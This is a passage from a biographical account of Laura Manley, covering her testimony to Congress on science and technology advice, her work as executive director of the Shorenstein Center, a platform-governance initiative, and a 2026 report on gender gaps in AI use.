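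Congress had asked in its 2019 budget for a study of its science and technology resources, which the National Academy of Public Administration carried out. McCord presented the resulting hybrid plan. The GAO would enlarge its team and separate it as far as possible from the auditors, while the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background research for members, would offer more quick help. A small new office under a science and technology adviser would help committees recruit experts and report each year on expected developments in the field. Congress would review the results after two years and could still create a full OTA.

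NAPA's case against starting with the OTA was mostly about feasibility. McCord said his panel did not oppose reviving it but doubted that Congress would pay for something it had declined to fund for 25 years. Casten called that a political conclusion and asked for a scientific one, which McCord did not supply. Still, it is reasonable to consider whether Congress would keep funding an agency it has already closed once.

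Manley and NAPA agreed that more advice would be wasted unless Congress had the staff and time to use it. Their studies were not fully independent, because NAPA had reviewed TAPP's interview plan and commented on TAPP's study at several stages, and NAPA's staff had interviewed Manley for their own study. Persons, who described the two studies as reaching this conclusion independently, found their agreement significant.

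The Belfer Center also published *The Congressional Futures Office*, in which Tudor and Warner proposed another kind of new body. They thanked Manley for her help.

### Testimony to House appropriators, March 2020

Three months later Manley addressed the subcommittee that writes Congress's own budget. She was one of ten public witnesses, who each had about five minutes to speak. Her requests were more specific this time, and the first was to resume funding the OTA.

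In her written statement in *Laura Manley on Congressional Science and Technology Expertise*, Manley (2020) argued that a rebuilt OTA offered "the best opportunity" to give members objective and responsive advice. The GAO's team could fill part of the gap, but several people TAPP had consulted doubted that an auditing agency could change its culture enough to give forward-looking advice on demand.

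Her formal position had changed from accepting either agency to preferring one, though her views had changed less, given her answers in December and the study's call for a new agency the previous September. She cited no new evidence against the GAO, only the research TAPP had done in 2018 and 2019. Her audience may have influenced the change, since this subcommittee had already proposed money for the OTA.

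Manley wanted the new OTA to be run by both parties and both chambers, employ independent experts, consult widely, and offer options instead of solutions. The old OTA had most of these features, but they did not protect it from charges of bias or from closure. The main change she proposed was for the agency to serve every member of Congress, not only senior leaders, which might give it more defenders.

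Her second request was for a fund to help offices and committees hire people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Congress relied heavily on fellows paid by outside organizations. In the latest round, she said, there was demand for 100 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science but enough money for only 33. TAPP's 2019 study had put demand at twice the supply, a smaller but still large shortage. Fellows also tend to leave just as they have learned how Congress works.

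In her spoken testimony (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), she suggested starting the fund with $1 million. At the average House salary of $57,000 given in her written statement, that would pay for about 17 people, or a quarter of the shortfall in fellows. Experienced engineers would cost more. The fund could test the idea, but it would not come close to meeting the demand she described.

Her third request was higher pay and larger staffs. She pointed out that the allowance House members use to run their offices had fallen 15% in a decade, after inflation. According to TAPP's study, though, the 2019 allowance was worth about as much as the one in 1996, so the fall had mostly reversed an earlier rise. Her case is stronger when it includes workload, because the average member represented nearly 16% more people in 2017 than in 2000.

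The other witnesses were divided over which agency to support. Daniel Lips of the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, asked for more money for the GAO's team. He said that in each year since 2012 the GAO had saved taxpayers more than $100 for every dollar it cost. That figure comes from the GAO's own estimates and covers all its work, so it doesn't show how well the agency assesses technology. Maurice Turner of the Center for Democracy and Technology called for a dedicated technology assessment office. First Branch Forecast's *House Legislative Branch Appropriations* (2020), a summary of the hearing, listed Manley's three requests alongside theirs.

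Tim Ryan, the subcommittee's chairman, called better connections between technical talent and Congress "a noble goal" but promised no money. He closed the hearing by noting that 11 subcommittees would have to share a $2.5 billion increase that year.

### What Congress did afterwards

Congress has not revived the OTA. The $6 million in the 2019 House bill was evidently not in the final budget, since Manley was still asking for the agency's funding the following March. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) did not list the OTA among the bodies funded by Congress's annual budget bill. The OTA was also missing from the Service's March list for the previous year's bill.

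The GAO is on both lists, but its funding may be cut. The House bill for fiscal year 2027 would reduce the agency's funding and eliminate more than 1,000 jobs, according to *Legislative Branch* by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the bill. The bill is only a proposal, but in 2020 the whole agency requested funding for 3,250 employees, so losing that many jobs would make it hard to sustain a science team of 140.

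There is no evidence that Manley's testimony changed a law or a budget. House appropriators had proposed the OTA money months before TAPP published its study. But some people in the debate read her work closely. Beyer had underlined passages of TAPP's study, Persons cited it by page number, and Roll Call's *American Competitiveness Requires a Smarter Congress* (2019) quoted it alongside NAPA's findings. TAPP later published a sequel, also titled *Building a 21st Century Congress*, on bringing technologists into policymaking.

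## Executive director of the Shorenstein Center since 2021

### The appointment

The Shorenstein Center announced Manley's appointment in August 2021, and she started on 7 September. Nieman Lab's *The Shorenstein Center names Laura Manley as its next executive director* (2021) reported the appointment on 12 August. Yan reported that her predecessor, Setti Warren, had left earlier that year to run the Kennedy School's Institute of Politics. Manley joined Nancy Gibbs, the center's director and a former editor-in-chief of *Time*, who told colleagues in an email that the center was at a "pivotal time."

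Manley presented the move as a continuation of her earlier work. In the Shorenstein Center announcement, she said she had spent a decade trying to get people good information and data for their decisions, and that "the media, journalists, and policymakers are a critical part of this equation." This fairly describes her record, since she had worked at CODE on getting government data to companies and at TAPP on getting technical advice to Congress. Her work had not yet covered the press. The announcement is a press release, though, and people rarely use those to explain why they are leaving their old job.

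The announcement also credited her early mental health work with shaping how she manages people, including her concern for the wellbeing of her staff.

### What the center does, and her job there

The Shorenstein Center studies media and how essential information reaches the public. Its mission, according to Manley's Harvard Kennedy School biography, is to protect the "information ecosystem" and support democracy by addressing "the crises of trust and truth." It funds research, gives awards, runs publications and has hosted more than 300 fellows since 1986. Its *Publications & Resources* page lists 17 past and present research initiatives, including the HKS Misinformation Review, an academic journal, and The Journalist's Resource, which explains research to reporters.

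Much of the center's output in fall 2026 was about the midterm elections. One survey found that two-thirds of Americans were unsure how to vote by mail. Another found that most voters in states with no voter ID requirement wrongly believed they needed ID. The center also published work on other subjects, including a November paper on marketing independent documentaries.

The Shorenstein Center's *Our Team* page lists Gibbs as director and Manley as executive director, but does not say how they divide the work. Only Gibbs is also a professor at the Kennedy School. At university centers like this, the director is usually a professor who sets the intellectual direction and represents the center in public, while the executive director manages the staff, budget and programs. Manley had a similar arrangement with Carter at TAPP.

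Her job now seems to include more research than that division suggests. She was still executive director as of November 2026, and according to her current Shorenstein Center biography she "leads research and strategy at the intersection of AI, media and democracy."

### The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative

Manley was still running TAPP and was about to move to the Shorenstein Center when that center and TAPP's parent, the Belfer Center, launched the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI) in August 2021. Gibbs and Carter co-chaired it. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Harvard Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*, the initiative would produce public reports and briefings on how to reform digital platforms, both by law and through the companies' own rules.

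Over two years, DIGI's researchers studied seven areas of public concern: declining press freedom, online extremism, misinformation, privacy, antitrust, mental and physical health, and financial security. They consulted more than 100 experts and other interested people through interviews, working groups, briefings and written reviews, and studied how other industries came to be regulated. They mainly asked what mix of self-governance and government regulation could hold platforms accountable while preserving their benefits. Carter had drawn much the same question from Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony.

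The answer came in July 2023, in the Shorenstein Center's *Towards Digital Platforms and Public Purpose*. Its researchers proposed starting with the risks platforms create for people and society, which they sorted into seven kinds:

- mental and physical health
- financial security
- privacy
- social and reputational wellbeing
- professional security
- sovereignty
- the strength of public goods

For example, a scam aimed at older users would fall under financial security, and foreign interference in an election would fall under sovereignty. Companies would then disclose what they know about each risk, and new standards bodies would work out how to measure and limit it. Regulators could later build on those standards.

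The researchers did not want to wait for Congress. They wrote that Canada, India and Europe had made progress on governing platforms, while the United States was stuck in arguments about free speech, national competitiveness and free markets. They thought market pressure could get companies and outside experts to begin the work, as it had in other industries.

This is the weakest part of the plan. The researchers themselves identified the problem as technology companies withholding important information about how their products affect people. A company with damaging findings has a strong reason to keep withholding them unless investors, customers or the law penalize it for doing so. A common disclosure standard would at least make it obvious which companies had refused to follow it. The report also deliberately offered a process instead of specific rules, so it is hard to say what would have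 counted as adopting it, let alone whether anyone did.

In 2023 and 2024, a team at the Shorenstein Center produced case studies and other resources on reducing online harms. The initiative then ended, according to the center's *Democracy and Internet Governance* page.

Manley's own contribution is unclear. The project page lists her, Gibbs and a research assistant as "related people." The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative's *Acknowledgements* credit TAPP and a Shorenstein project on technology and social change, but name no one except the two co-chairs. Gibbs signed the final report's opening letter. Manley probably helped plan TAPP's share before she left and supervised the Shorenstein staff afterwards, but that is a guess from her titles. The ideas in the report sound much more like Carter's.

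### How AI entered her work

Manley was already familiar with AI, since TAPP had published factsheets on AI and machine learning while she was director. The concern in 2021 was threats to the information ecosystem in general, and the announcement of her Shorenstein appointment did not mention AI.

In October 2023, Gibbs introduced a Harvard event on AI and democracy by predicting that history would remember 2024 as "the first AI election," according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, led the discussion and suggested that the world might be entering a third industrial revolution. The event is evidence of the center's interest in AI, though not of Manley's part in it.

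Manley's biographies roughly date the change in her own role. As of 19 September 2025, a Shorenstein Center biography on the website of Concordia, a conference organizer, still introduced her by describing the center's mission on trust and truth. By November 2026, the center's website put AI first in its description of her work. People update their biographies late, so her work may have changed sooner.

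The Shorenstein Center studies how journalists and independent creators use generative AI, what that means for authorship and accuracy, and how the technology may change the economics of the media, according to the center's *Generative AI* page. It also studies misinformation and the rules governments are developing. A related program on emerging technologies studies whether AI can improve policymaking and how it affects the transparency of public decisions, which is closer to Manley's work at TAPP.

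The fullest account of AI under her own name is a report on women.

### The report on women and AI

The Shorenstein Center published *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* on 14 October 2026. Manley's name comes first among the five authors, which suggests that she led the work. The others are Allison Wan, Brian Friedberg, Gibbs and Matthew Baum, a professor at the center.

Manley and her co-authors examined whether the gender gap in AI extends to people outside the industry. People often discuss the gap as an employment problem because women hold few of the industry's technical and senior jobs. The researchers combined a survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), one of the center's research initiatives, with volunteers' browsing records from the National Internet Observatory. They also analyzed news coverage and reviewed earlier research.

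| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Survey of more than 5,000 US adults | Women are more likely than men never to have used AI, and less likely to use it regularly |
| Employed adults in the survey | Women report less access to AI training and mentorship, and less encouragement to use AI at work |
| Desktop browsing records | There is no statistically significant difference in ever having used AI. Among users, men spend 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9% |
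| More than 78,000 US news articles | Men's names appear in AI headlines 14.6 times as often as women's, and men appear as experts 4.3 times as often |

The survey and the browsing records seem to conflict on whether fewer women than men have ever tried AI, most likely because they measure different things. In browsing records, one visit to a chatbot counts as use. In a survey, a person who tried a chatbot once may have forgotten it or may not think it counts. If women use AI more lightly, as the figures on browsing time suggest, more women than men would answer "never" for these reasons.

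The choice of device could also matter. Desktop records miss people who use AI only on a phone, so a gap between women and men in that group would appear only in the survey. "No statistically significant difference" means that any difference between women and men was too small to distinguish from chance among the volunteers, not that there was none. The volunteers also may not be typical of the public.

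Whether a survey finds a gender gap may depend a good deal on which tools it asks about. In February 2026, 44% of both men and women said they used ChatGPT, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But more men than women said they used Google's Gemini (29% to 20%), Microsoft's Copilot (22% to 13%) and Anthropic's Claude (9% to 4%). Women's use of chatbots had also risen faster than men's since 2024. Pew's figures are self-reported too, so self-reporting doesn't always produce a gap.

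The worldwide gap in use is better established. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, reported that researchers at Harvard Business School combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries and found that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. That average covers many countries and isn't a good guide to the United States in late 2026.

The better-supported American finding is that, among people who use AI, men use it more. The share of browsing time they spend on it is about 1.6 times women's. Since this compares shares, the difference in hours could be larger or smaller if men and women spend different amounts of time at a computer.

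#### Why more use is not the goal

Manley and her co-authors ask whether women have an equal chance to understand AI and get something useful from it, an equal say in how companies build it, and equal standing in the public debate. They reject the conclusion that these numbers mean women should use AI more and trust it more.

This framing is sensible because a low rate of use can have very different causes. It is a problem if a woman's employer offers training mainly to her male colleagues, but not if she knows what a chatbot can do and decides she doesn't need one. Similarly, men in the survey had little trust in AI and women had even less, but raising women's trust to the level of men's would help them only if the tools deserved it.

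Women in the survey were also more likely to associate AI with worry and anxiety, and men with curiosity and excitement. A California survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar split, with 36% of men and 18% of women expecting AI to improve the state's economy. More women also answered "don't know" to nearly all of its questions about the economy and work. Some may have lacked information, and some may have been reasonably cautious about a technology whose effects are still uncertain.

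The workplace findings are the most useful for anyone who wants to act on the report. Among both women and men, those with training, mentorship and encouragement used AI more, felt more confident with it and saw more value in it. Employers control all three, so they could fix unequal support fairly quickly. But the survey shows only that support and use are correlated. Companies may train the people whose jobs suit AI best, and enthusiasts may seek out training. An experiment that offered training to employees at random would be a much better test.

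#### Women in the news about AI

The most striking number in the report is the headline ratio, which means that women receive only about 6% of the mentions of named men and women in AI headlines. The ratio partly reflects who holds power in the industry, because a reporter covering a company usually has to name its chief executive, and most of the people who run large AI companies are men.

The ratio for experts, about 19% women, is better evidence about journalism, because reporters choose whom to call. But the ratio also depends on who works in the field, and men hold most of the technical jobs in AI. To know whether reporters overlook women, one would have to compare the 19% with women's share of the qualified experts in each subject.

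Survey respondents, both women and men, also said that AI development and AI-generated content represented men's needs and perspectives better than women's. Few said they often saw women featured as experts in AI news. These perceptions don't establish that the content itself is biased.

#### What the report adds

The center does not appear to have published an earlier report on the gender gap in AI, and Manley and her co-authors describe theirs as a baseline. The closest predecessor is CHIP50's *AI across America*, a survey of nearly 21,000 people published in August 2025. It found that half of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. West Virginia, at 33%, was the only state below 40%.

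The earlier survey mainly mapped AI use by state and region. The 2026 survey had about a quarter as many respondents, so it is less suited to comparing states, but it examines support at work, trust and representation alongside use, and checks some of what people report against their browsing. The news analysis also measures something no survey of users could. It is too early to know whether employers or editors will act on the findings.

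### Teaching

Manley has taught for much of this period. According to her current Shorenstein Center biography, she teaches Data-Driven Decision Making for Business Leaders at Harvard Extension School, and she previously taught at Columbia's School of Professional Studies and at NYU's Wagner school, where her course was Data for Social Innovation. Her older Harvard Kennedy School biography lists the NYU post as current. Her courses have stayed close to her first specialty, helping people who aren't data scientists use data.
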